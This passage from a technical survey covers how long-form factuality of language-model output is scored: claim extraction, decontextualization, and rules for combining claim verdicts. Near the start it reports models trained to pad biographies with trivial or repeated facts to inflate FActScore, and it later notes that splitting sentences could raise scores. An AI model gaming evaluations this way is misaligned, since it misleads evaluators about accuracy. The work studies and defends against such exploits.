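A model can raise its score by exploiting the lack of a fixed point at which splitting stops. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times gets perfect factual precision. F1@K doesn't prevent such padding either.

They tested the weakness by training two models to exploit it. One was Mistral 7B, a small open model, and the other was GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Each learned to write biographies full of obvious facts in one version and of repeated facts in another. Jiang and colleagues then scored the results with FActScore, with and without their filter, Core:

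| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 thus outscored an ordinary Mistral biography by 28 points, though its text contained almost no information. In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

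Core works between extraction and verification. It gives each claim c a weight for how much it tells the reader:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists", and P(c | H) is the probability that c is true given those statements. A claim that H makes certain has a weight of 0. Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight, where no chosen claim may follow from another and a minimum share of the chosen claims must follow from the text. The verifier checks only the chosen claims.

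The filter would remove "Marie Curie was a person" from the six Curie claims. It would also keep only one of the two chemistry claims, because the claim that she won the prize in 1910 implies the claim that she won it. The filter should keep the claim with the year, which carries more information, and the score would then return to 3/4.

The same weighting sometimes leads Core to keep a larger claim instead of its parts. For example, a model that is uncertain about a coin toss might write that the coin landed heads and tails. If that sentence is split into two claims, one is true and the score is 0.5. Core keeps the joint claim because it is less probable than its parts would suggest. The joint claim is false, so the score is 0.

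Jiang and colleagues judged Core by how it responds to padding and didn't compare it with human verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show that Core's scores are closer to those a person would give. The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary text. With SAFE as the checker, it lowered the score of Mistral's medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, though it barely changed the score of Mistral's ordinary biographies (61.7% to 61.3%).

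### Claims that have lost their context

A claim can also contain too little detail to identify who or what it is about. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If a response credits her with a medal in athletics and the splitter returns only "Ann Jansson was a medallist", evidence about another Ann Jansson could confirm the claim and raise the score.

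Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular" facts. A molecular fact must mean the same on its own as it did in the response, and among the rewrites that achieve this, it should be the one that the most evidence documents would support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and her club would make the claim harder to confirm, since few pages that mention her give all of those details. Gunjal and Durrett first ask GPT-4 Turbo whether several people share the name, then have it add a distinguishing detail such as a profession.

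Gunjal and Durrett compared four ways of writing claims, using 726 claims from biographies of people with namesakes. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic claims, 73.4% for SAFE's rewriting step, 74.7% for molecular facts, and 76.2% for a simple instruction to add context. But in a small sample of 25 claims, they judged 56% of the simple instruction's rewrites longer than necessary, compared with 24% for molecular facts. Every method did poorly on unsupported claims; molecular facts did best, getting 38.8% of them right.

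Adding context to a claim does harm when the evidence supports the original claim but not the added detail. Gunjal and Durrett generated such evidence for claims from Wang and colleagues' collection, and found that 1.7% of SAFE's rewrites and 9.6% of the simple ones had picked up an unnecessary detail that could fail an otherwise supported claim. For biographies with 35 claims each, that is about one claim in every two biographies with SAFE and about three in every biography with the simple rewrites.

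Metropolitansky and Larson argue that reading a claim isn't enough to tell whether it has enough context. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith said so about electric vehicles and opposes regulation elsewhere, a search may refute the claim even though the original sentence was true. They therefore compare the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that contains all the available context. With Google Search for evidence, the two verdicts disagreed for 11.5% to 13% of claims across four extraction methods. Some of the disagreement may come from the search itself, since each version triggers its own queries. The errors also ran in both directions, so some cancel out in an average.

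### Adding context to small claims

Decontextualization restores context that splitting removes, so the two steps partly undo each other. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with a biography that called Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting alone gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Two are true, so the sentence scores 0.67. If a rewriting step then adds context to each claim, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". All three claims now contain the false decade, and the score drops to 0. Rewriting the whole sentence before splitting it produces an extra claim, "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", which an earlier sentence had already contributed. Three of the four claims are then true, and the score is 0.75.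 Under an all-or-nothing rule, the sentence fails in all three cases.

The effect was large on real text. Using the 12 models' biographies and the R-ND prompt, Wanner and colleagues got an average FActScore of 33.0% for bare claims and 46.0% after rewriting them. The small LLaMA-based verifier in this experiment apparently handled pronouns poorly, even though they should do little harm when FActScore checks claims only against the subject's own page. In a related comparison, rewriting changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and 3% from true to false, and nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun.

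The paper's own method, DnDScore, has the verifier judge the bare claim, with the rewritten version as context. This helps when the rewriting step makes a mistake. In one example, the claim was that a Mexican wrestler began his wrestling career, and the rewriting step had added a different wrestler's real name. FActScore rejected the rewritten claim, while DnDScore accepted the bare one.

With DnDScore, the averages ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how the claims and the context were made. The highest average came from rewriting each sentence before splitting it, which is the order that repeats facts. Filtering with Core lowered it only to 59.2%, but the filter let through several claims that Dr. Dre was a rapper. Without human verdicts for the claims, nobody can say which average is closest to the truth. The biographies were the same throughout, yet the lowest and highest averages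 overall, 33.0% and 61.5%, are further apart than the human-annotated scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

### Dropped, invented and unverifiable claims

Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft Research, measured what extractors leave out and what they should have left out. They broke the sentences of 396 Microsoft Copilot answers into pieces of information, which they call elements, and sorted these into verifiable and unverifiable. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the stars and the stripes, and one unverifiable element, that the flag is iconic. They also checked whether each claim followed from its sentence and context. They compared VeriScore, SAFE, the DnD prompt (which splits and rewrites in one step) and their own extractor, Claimify:

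| Extractor | Verifiable elements included | Unverifiable elements left out or only implied | Claims that follow from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% |

VeriScore rarely extracts opinions, but it misses 44% of the verifiable material. This lowers recall. It doesn't change factual precision if the missing claims are as accurate as the rest, but it inflates precision if they are the vague or difficult ones. SAFE and DnD keep most of the facts but also most of the opinions, which can lower the writer's score, as the torch sentence did under FActScore. The denominators also differ greatly, since the entailment check covered 7,420 claims from VeriScore and 27,717 from DnD. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the test and the winning extractor, and a language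 model assigned the element labels, though they checked 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

Claimify first has a language model check whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and remove the rest. It then looks for ambiguity. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both companies did both, or that each did one. If the context shows which meaning is intended, the model rewrites the sentence and splits it into claims. If not, Claimify skips the entire sentence, including any parts that were clear.

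Between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences were skipped, depending on the language model. A skipped sentence adds nothing to the score, so any error in it goes unnoticed. The alternative is to guess what the sentence meant, but a wrong guess scores the writer on a claim the writer never made.

### Matching the claim size to the verifier

If no size is correct in itself, the best size may be whatever the verifier handles well. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the size of a claim as

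atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, two facts give 1, and four give 2. Fragments that are partly trivial, such as "String exists" from a claim about a book called *The String*, get −1. (The definition still requires someone to count the facts. The Curie sentence has atomicity 2 if it contains four and 2.3 if it contains five.)

One study built claims containing different numbers of facts by repeatedly merging or splitting the human-written claims in Min and colleagues' data. It then measured each verifier's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Confidence was closely correlated with accuracy (0.88). With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 verifier was most confident when each claim contained one fact, an older LLaMA verifier when it contained two, and a small T5 model trained for the task when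 it contained four.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. The network earns a reward when the verifier is more confident about the pieces than about the whole. They combine the verdicts on the pieces with a logical AND, so the original text passes only if every piece passes. They report that, compared with fixed prompts, this raised confidence by an average of 0.07 and accuracy by an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1.

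The accuracy gain comes from PerplexityAI's text. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, the network was less accurate than all four fixed prompts in each of the three verifier set-ups. With retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 0.65, against 0.81 to 0.89 for the prompts. The prompts' lead may mean little, though, because in one set-up all four had the same accuracy, 0.835. This suggests that the strict rule was marking every claim false and that about 83.5% of them were false.

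A more recent comparison, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, suggests that verdicts are less accurate when text is split into very many or very few claims. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported text. Across six test settings, FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per input and reached 65.5%, while Lu and colleagues' method produced 1.7 and reached 65.9%. A splitter trained on both verifier accuracy and claim quality produced 8.1 claims and reached 71.8%. The systems didn't all use the same language models, so claim size can't explain every difference. In a more closely matched test, the same small Llama model split single ChatGPT sentences, and a sentence counted as supported only if all its claims did. FActScore's prompt produced 11.1 claims per sentence on average and reached 73.7%, while VeriScore's produced 2.9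 and reached 82.8%.

### Partial credit for a wrong detail

Liu and colleagues designed TriQua to keep a claim's context without marking the whole claim wrong because of one detail. It writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as dates as separate qualifiers. The chemistry claim becomes (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) with the qualifier (time: 1910). The verifier checks the whole fact and marks the wrong words. The base fact and each qualifier count as one unit each, so this claim gets half credit because only the date is wrong.

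If TriQua treated all three dates in the Curie sentence this way, it would count six units, five of them supported, for a score of 0.83. Padding the sentence with "Marie Curie was a person" also gave a score of 0.83.

On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points when the verifier was a large Qwen model. VeriScore's differed by 9.0. TriQua's difference grew to 9.2 points when Liu and colleagues made it judge each fact together with its qualifiers, and to 8.5 when they let repeated units count more than once. The improvements are small, and the comparison favors TriQua somewhat because the human scores also count small atomic claims. An all-or-nothing rule removes the partial credit, and when Liu and colleagues applied one to short claims, TriQua rejected too many that were supported.

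### What an all-or-nothing rule ignores and what it magnifies

The table shows how each splitting fault affects the score under the two rules, for the Curie sentence as written and with the year corrected to 1911. It assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the splitter does | With 1910: share of claims | With 1910: all-or-nothing | With 1911: share of claims | With 1911: all-or-nothing |
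|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original four claims | 0.75 | Fail | 1.00 | Pass |
| Adds a trivial or repeated true claim | 0.80 | Fail | 1.00 | Pass |
| Drops the birthplace | 0.67 | Fail | 1.00 | Pass |
| Adds the chemistry prize and its year to every claim as context | 0 | Fail | 1.00 | Pass |
| Drops the chemistry claim, or only its year | 1.00 | Pass | 1.00 | Pass |
| Adds a claim that no evidence supports | 0.60 | Fail | 0.80 | Fail |

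Under the all-or-nothing rule, a sentence's verdict doesn't change if the split adds padding, repeats a claim or drops a true one. It also doesn't change if one error is spread over several claims, because a single false claim is enough to fail the sentence. But real verifiers make mistakes, so each extra claim, even a duplicate, is another chance for a wrong verdict.

When an extractor misses the false detail, it distorts the all-or-nothing verdict more than the claim-level score. The verdict changes from fail to pass, while the score rises from 0.75 to 1. Extractors that skip a lot of verifiable text, as VeriScore does, are the most likely to make this error.

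An extra claim without support has the opposite effect and makes a true sentence fail. The claim may be one the splitter invented, an opinion the extractor should have left out, or a fragment that no longer identifies its subject. Invented claims alone could make many true sentences fail. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, 10.9% of DnD's claims and 3.4% of SAFE's did not follow from the source. If all such claims failed verification and occurred independently, a true sentence split into four claims would fail 37% of the time with DnD and 13% of the time with SAFE. The real rates are probably lower, since some invented claims happen to be true and invented claims tend to cluster in difficult sentences.

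In their study of splitting methods, Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every claim that the source sentence doesn't support, then verifying the rest. With FActScore's prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. This step can't restore a claim that the splitter dropped, and it doesn't remove an opinion that the writer expressed.

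## By what rules can claim verdicts become one sentence verdict?

Once a fact-checker has a verdict on every claim, it needs a rule for turning those verdicts into one verdict on the sentence. A short response is enough to compare the rules:

- **Sentence A:** "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1910." Three claims are supported and one is contradictory.
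- **Sentence B:** "She shared the physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel." Both claims are supported.
- **Sentence C:** "She disliked train journeys." Suppose the search finds nothing either way, so the only claim is inconclusive.

Five of the seven claims are supported, so the response scores 71% by claims.

### The ordered rule

Several research groups that use three verdicts combine them in the same order:

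1. If any claim is contradictory, the sentence is contradictory.
2. Otherwise, if any claim is inconclusive, the sentence is inconclusive.
3. Otherwise, the sentence is supported.

Huang and colleagues applied this rule to the claim verdicts of VeriScore, FIRE and FactCheck-GPT, then merged the contradictory and inconclusive labels into "unsupported". Under the rule, sentence A is contradictory, B is supported and C is inconclusive, so after the merger one sentence in three is supported, or 33%. The order of the labels then no longer matters, because a sentence is supported only if all its claims are.

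When "refuted" and "unsettled" stay separate labels, the rule should check for a refuted part first. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020), whose fact-checker *LOREN* gives a verdict on each phrase of a claim, explain that one refuted phrase makes the whole statement false, even if the evidence doesn't settle another phrase. "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 and disliked train journeys" is false because the date is wrong, even if the evidence doesn't settle whether she disliked train journeys. The annotation guidelines of *AVeriTeC* (2023) give the same instruction for a claim with one refuted part and one unsettled part. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) applies the same order in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rule is the "and" of Stephen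 Kleene's three-valued logic.

The *ElementCheck* prompt has the verifier judge the parts of a single claim in much the same way, so a fact-checker may apply the rule twice, first within each claim and then across the claims in the sentence.

The ordered rule uses a separate verdict for each claim, which can hide a conflict between claims. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coin that landed "heads and tails". If there is no evidence about the toss, each claim is inconclusive and so is the sentence, even though it can't be true.

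### Failing only on contradiction, and majority votes

A more lenient rule fails a sentence only if the evidence contradicts one of its claims. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this rule to whole responses in *RefChecker*, a fact-checker that writes claims as triplets of subject, relation and object. They flagged a response as contradictory if any of its triplets was contradictory, so that they could compare their system with others that judge a response as a whole.

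Under this rule, A fails while B and C pass, for a score of 67%. The argument for the rule is that a poor search can make the verdict on a good sentence inconclusive. But the rule also passes any made-up claim that no web page discusses. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, 97% would pass if only contradictions counted as failures, compared with 55% if inconclusive claims failed too. Professional fact-checkers also differ in how they treat missing evidence. *AVeriTeC* notes that many agencies mark a claim as refuted when they find no support for it, but under its own guidelines, annotators label such claims "not enough evidence".

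The software's documentation, PyPI's *RefChecker for Fine-grained Hallucination Detection*, offers three ways to combine the labels of a response:

- "Strict" is the ordered rule. The example response is contradictory.
- "Major" picks the label with the most claims. The example response is supported.
- "Soft", the default, doesn't pick a label. It reports the share of each: 5/7 supported, 1/7 inconclusive and 1/7 contradictory.

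For users who want a single number, Hu and colleagues suggest counting a supported claim as 1, an inconclusive one as 0 and a contradictory one as −1. The example then averages 4/7, or 0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unlike factual precision, this average penalizes a contradictory claim more than an inconclusive one.

The majority rule, applied to one sentence at a time, passes A and B and fails C. The score is again 67%, but the contradiction-only rule passed C and failed A. Two rules can therefore give the same percentage and disagree about most of the sentences. Because the majority rule picks the most common verdict, it can also pass a sentence with fewer than half of its claims supported, such as one with three supported, two contradictory and two inconclusive claims.

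A threshold rule passes a sentence if at least a set share of its claims is supported. A threshold of 100% is the all-or-nothing rule. Lower thresholds allow some errors, but they also make the verdict depend on how the splitter divides the sentence into claims. With a threshold of 80%, sentence A fails when it is split into four claims, of which three are supported (75%). It passes when the splitter separates the chemistry prize from its year, because four of five claims are then supported (80%).

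*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) combines a verdict on the whole sentence with verdicts on its parts. A "contradicted" or "supported" verdict on the whole sentence stands only if the model gives at least one part the same verdict. Otherwise the final verdict is neutral. The rule is meant to let users trace each verdict to particular words, and it does little to catch errors. If the model wrongly judged sentence A as a whole to be supported, that verdict would stand, because three of its parts are supported.

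### A label for partial support

Sentence A is partly right, and some researchers give such sentences their own label. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) collected sentences from Wikipedia and the web pages they cite. A language model split each sentence into parts, three on average, and annotators judged whether the cited pages supported each part. By rule, a sentence is "supported" if all its parts are supported, "not supported" if none has any support, and "partially supported" otherwise. Sentence A would be partially supported, B supported and C not supported.

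In one portion of the data, 55.8% of the parts were supported but only 33.0% of the sentences. Another 54.7% of the sentences were partially supported and 12.3% were not supported. The drop from 55.8% to 33.0% is smaller than it would be if errors fell at random, since only about 17% of three-part sentences would then be free of them. Unsupported parts must tend to occur together. (The percentages say little about Wikipedia in general, because Kamoi and colleagues had removed the sentences that a weaker model judged to be supported in full.)

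The additional label helps someone correcting a text, who can keep most of a partially supported sentence. But it is broad, covering sentences with one unsupported part out of six as well as sentences with five. When Kamoi and colleagues tested models on the data, they merged "partially supported" with "not supported", which restored the all-or-nothing rule.

A longer scale can distinguish degrees of partial support. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) breaks a claim into yes-or-no questions and maps the answers onto a six-grade scale, with "pants on fire" as the lowest grade. On 50 claims, the result differed from the fact-checkers' verdict by an average of one grade. One claim with two "yes" and two "no" answers came out as "half true", while the fact-checkers had called it "barely true". Counting answers assumes that every question matters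 equally and that "yes" always favors the claim. The second assumption fails if the claim is that someone implied something and the question is whether they did *not* imply it.

### Minimum, mean and product

Many verifiers produce a probability that a claim is supported, which a fact-checker can combine before choosing a label. Suppose a verifier gives 0.95 to every supported claim in the example, 0.02 to the claim with the wrong year and 0.30 to the claim about trains:

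| Sentence | Minimum | Mean | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a sentence needs a score above 0.5 to pass, A passes under the mean and fails under the other three rules. The minimum is the numerical form of the all-or-nothing rule, since one low claim score is enough to fail the sentence. Under the mean, high scores on other claims can make up for a low one.

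*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses the mean to check summaries against the documents they summarize, averaging over the sentences of a summary rather than the claims in a sentence. A model estimates how strongly each sentence of the document supports each sentence of the summary. For each summary sentence, the method keeps only the highest estimate, because one supporting passage is enough. It then averages these estimates. In the paper's example, the three sentences of a summary get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets 0.67. It would get 0.985 without the unsupported third sentence, and 0.04 if the method used the minimum instead of the mean.

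Keeping only the highest estimate makes the score sensitive to a single mistaken value. Laban and colleagues therefore trained a second version, which sorts all the estimates for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was 74.4% on six datasets, five points above earlier methods. This version still averages the sentence scores at the end, so one bad sentence may have little effect on a long summary's score.

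Kamoi and colleagues considered the minimum more intuitive but found it "quite sensitive to mistakes" by the verifier or the splitter. They chose the harmonic mean as a compromise between the minimum and the ordinary mean. In the table, the harmonic mean is much closer to the minimum and moves away from it only when the lowest value isn't very low.

The product appears in Chen and colleagues' work as a smooth version of the ordered rule. If pᵢ is the probability that part i is supported and rᵢ the probability that it is contradicted, then for n parts

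P(supported) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

P(contradictory) = 1 − (1 − r₁) · (1 − r₂) · … · (1 − rₙ)

P(inconclusive) = 1 − P(supported) − P(contradictory)

For sentence A, let r be 0.01 for each true claim and 0.90 for the false one. The sentence is then supported with probability 0.02, contradictory with probability 0.90 and inconclusive with probability 0.08. Chen and colleagues needed the smooth version for training because their data had labels for whole claims but not for the phrases within them. The formulas let the training process infer verdicts on the phrases from the claim's label.

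Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the verdicts are independent. If two claims each have a 0.8 probability of being true and are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.64, the product. If both rest on the same web page and are either both right or both wrong, it is 0.8, the minimum. Claims in one sentence often share evidence, so the correct probability will usually lie between the product and the minimum.

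### Leaving the combination to a model

A developer can ask a language model for the overall verdict instead of using a fixed formula. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), the model receives a claim and the answers to several questions about it. Its instructions, which amount to the ordered rule in prose, are to list the claim's parts, decide whether the answers support or refute each one, and then combine the results. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) also has a language model combine the verdicts, but gives it the original claim and the evidence too. The paper leaves a comparison with fixed rules to future work, so it doesn't establish that the model combines verdicts better than a formula would. A model can at least detect that a sentence uses "or" where a formula assumes "and". But nobody can work out the sentence verdict from the claim verdicts alone, and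 two models may combine the same verdicts differently.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) adds a fixed check after the model's judgment. The model outputs a verdict and reports how much of the claim the evidence covers. If the verdict is "supported" but the model hasn't reported that the evidence covers the claim's assertions, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

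*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates the verdicts on all the claims in a response together. It links each claim to the retrieved passages, and the passages to one another, in a network. Every claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and every passage with a high one, such as 0.99. A language model then estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts a claim and whether two passages agree. Finally, an inference algorithm finds the probabilities that best fit all of these links.

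In their example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, which leaves the claim with a probability of 0.32. The search then finds a third passage, which doesn't mention the claim but contradicts the second passage. This weakens the objection to the claim, and the claim's probability rises to 0.59. A fact-checker that judged the claim only against passages that mention it would have missed the third passage.

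Marinescu and colleagues count a claim as supported if it is more likely true than false, and then report factual precision and F1@K. They don't calculate sentence verdicts, but the network that gives their claim probabilities could also give the probability that all the claims in a sentence are true, which would remove the need to choose between the minimum and the product.

### The example under each rule

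The rows that need probabilities use the values from the previous table, and a sentence passes if it gets more than 0.5.

| Rule | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 71% |
| Ordered rule, labels merged | Fail | Pass | Fail | 33% |
| Contradiction only | Fail | Pass | Pass | 67% |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Fail | 67% |
| Threshold of 80% | Fail | Pass | Fail | 33% |
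| WiCE labels | Partial | Supported | Not supported | 33% supported, 33% partial |
| Mean of sentence means | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 58% |
| Mean probability | Pass | Pass | Fail | 67% |
| Minimum, harmonic mean or product | Fail | Pass | Fail | 33% |
| FactReasoner, claims above 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 71% |

The mean of sentence means (58%) is lower than the share of claims (71%), although neither is a strict rule. Sentence C contains one of the seven claims but is one of the three sentences, so its failure lowers the score more when every sentence counts equally.

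### Sentences with no verifiable claims

Suppose the response ends with "Her career was a torch in the dark." An extractor such as VeriScore's extracts no checkable claims from this sentence, so the share of claims stays at 71%. But the sentence-level score depends on how this fourth sentence counts. Under the ordered rule with merged labels, the score stays at 33% if the metaphor is left out, rises to 50% if it counts as supported, and falls to 25% if it counts as a failure.

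A programmer could make this choice without noticing. The statement "every claim in the sentence is supported" is true of a sentence with no claims, because there is no unsupported claim to make it false. A program that follows the ordered rule finds no contradictory or inconclusive claim, so it marks the metaphor as supported. The product formula gives the same result, because the product of no numbers is 1. The mean is undefined, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

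Huang and colleagues have a separate label, "None", for sentences that contain only opinion, vague speculation or rhetoric. But when they converted SAFE's verdicts, they counted each sentence in which SAFE had marked every claim irrelevant as a wrong answer by SAFE. RefChecker's documentation uses the label "Abstain" for responses that yield no claims, most of which are refusals to answer.

Leaving such sentences out seems the most sensible choice, provided that the extractor doesn't also skip sentences that contain errors.

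### The argument for all-or-nothing

Someone who writes sentence A asserts four things at once. In logic, a statement of the form "P and Q" is a conjunction, and it is true only if P and Q are both true. One of the four things is false, so the sentence is false. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, give the formula that an earlier fact-checker, FOLK, used for this:

V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ

Here V is the verdict on the whole, v₁ to vₚ are the verdicts on its p parts, and ∧ means "and".

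Under the conjunction rule, one false claim makes the whole sentence false, no matter how many true claims accompany it, including trivial ones added by the splitter. In Zheng and Lee's example, GPT-4o split a sentence saying that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team had lost all their international matches into two claims, one of which was that Ronaldo has a team. The sentence still counts as false because the other claim is false.

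The argument assumes that the claims, joined by "and", mean the same as the sentence. That isn't true of every sentence:

- **Either A or B.** "Curie won the chemistry prize in either 1910 or 1911" is true. If a splitter turns it into one claim for each year, the claim for 1910 is contradictory and the ordered rule fails the sentence. An "or" sentence needs the opposite rule, under which one supported part is enough.
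- **If A, then B.** "If Curie had won the chemistry prize in 1910, it would have come seven years after her physics prize" is also true, but both halves are false when read as separate claims. The *AVeriTeC* guidelines tell annotators to label a causal implication itself and not its component claims.
- **Reported speech.** "One biographer wrote that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910" is true if the biographer wrote it. A splitter that extracts the date as a claim of its own makes the sentence fail. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* has a separate check for claims with words such as "said", "wrote" or "according to". A second model call asks whether the evidence establishes who made the statement, what it was and when, and it can withhold the verdict if not.

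The majority rule and the mean also fail on these sentences, because the error comes from how the sentences are split into claims. The simplest fix is to keep an "or" statement, an "if" statement or a report of what someone said as a single claim. The ordered rule then works again. The reverse problem, where true parts form a false whole, is harder to fix by changing the rule.

A more serious difficulty is that the same argument applies to the whole response. A response asserts all of its sentences, so it is also a conjunction, and one wrong date makes a ten-page report false. There is no logical reason to apply the rule to sentences in particular. Doing so also makes the score depend on punctuation. If the writer had split the four claims of sentence A into four short sentences, the response would have six sentences, four of them supported, and its score under the ordered rule would be 67%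 instead of 33%. A model could raise its score this way without correcting any errors.

Another common objection is that an all-or-nothing rule treats a minor slip like a major error. Sentence A gets one date wrong by a year, yet it receives the same verdict as a sentence that says Curie was born in Paris and won the Peace Prize. One remedy is to fail a sentence only for major errors. OpenAI does this for whole responses, counting those with at least one *major* incorrect claim. Huang and colleagues rate claims on a scale that could serve the same purpose, from 1 for an irrelevant claim to 5 for one that a report's main conclusion depends on. They used the scale to decide which claims the experts should check, not to combine verdicts.

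Weighting claims by importance would answer only part of the objection, because an important claim can contain a small error. The claim about Curie's chemistry prize would get a high weight because the prize is central to her career, even though the date is nearly right. Importance also depends on the reader, since the exact year matters to someone compiling a timeline but not to someone who only wants to know which prizes she won. The strict rule avoids these judgments, and its verdict is clear because a sentence passes only if a reader could repeat it without saying anything false.

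### Do human labels follow the strict rule?

People who label whole sentences seem to overlook or forgive some small errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this on two datasets in which annotators had judged sentences from summaries against the source text. A language model split each sentence into about five claims. Five other models then judged each claim, and Zhang and colleagues combined the verdicts by the minimum and by the mean. The table shows how closely each result correlated with the human label:

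| Model judging the claims | TofuEval, minimum | TofuEval, mean | MSumBench, minimum | MSumBench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The mean was closer than the minimum to the human labels in all ten comparisons. This may be because people average, or because the models make mistakes, which affect the minimum more. One wrong verdict among five claims can change the minimum completely but moves the mean by only a fifth. To test this, Zhang and colleagues looked at sentences that people had approved although all five models rejected the same claim. These made up 13.9% of the approved sentences in TofuEval and 9.8% in MSumBench. They checked ten from each dataset by hand and confirmed an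 error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. If those small samples are typical, annotators missed an error in about 5% of the approved sentences. The other flagged sentences had no confirmed error, so faulty splitting or judging probably explains much of the gap between the two rules.

Some of the confirmed errors were minor slips of the kind the objection is about. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another said that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". Other errors were more serious, such as a sentence that presented a proposal to provide land for housing as a settled decision.

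Zhang and colleagues' main experiment applied the same test to whole summaries, with sentences as the parts. The mean did better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on two others. The two clearest results are less convincing than they look. One comes from HaluEval, which consists of 10,000 reference summaries labeled faithful and 10,000 hallucinated ones, so its labels seem to reflect a summary's source more than anyone's reading of it. The other comes from AggreFact-Other, where 54% of the sentences that an annotator sampled were unclear or fragments. A rule that passes a text if *any* sentence passes is too lenient to be a standard of accuracy, yet on that benchmark it matched the labels better than the mean did for two of the five models.

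Even slight leniency by annotators affects how researchers rank fact-checkers. If annotators pass sentences with small errors, a fact-checker that averages claim verdicts will agree with their labels more often than one that correctly fails every sentence with an error. WiCE avoids this problem because its annotators judged only the parts of each sentence, and a stated rule turns those judgments into sentence labels.

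## How far does an all-or-nothing rule lower a model's score?

Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of what an all-or-nothing rule costs a model. Assume that every claim verdict is correct, since a fact-checker's own mistakes have separate effects. Call a sentence clean if all its claims are supported, and let p be the model's factual precision. If each claim has the same probability p of being supported, whatever the verdicts on the other claims, a sentence with n claims is clean with probability

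pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 4, this is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.66. A model that gets 90% when every claim counts separately therefore gets 66% when one bad claim fails its sentence. The same formula applies to a whole response if n is the number of claims in the response:

| Factual precision | Clean with 4 claims | Clean with 10 claims | Clean with 35 claims | Clean with 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
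| 99% | 96% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 2.5% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 0.04% | about 0 |

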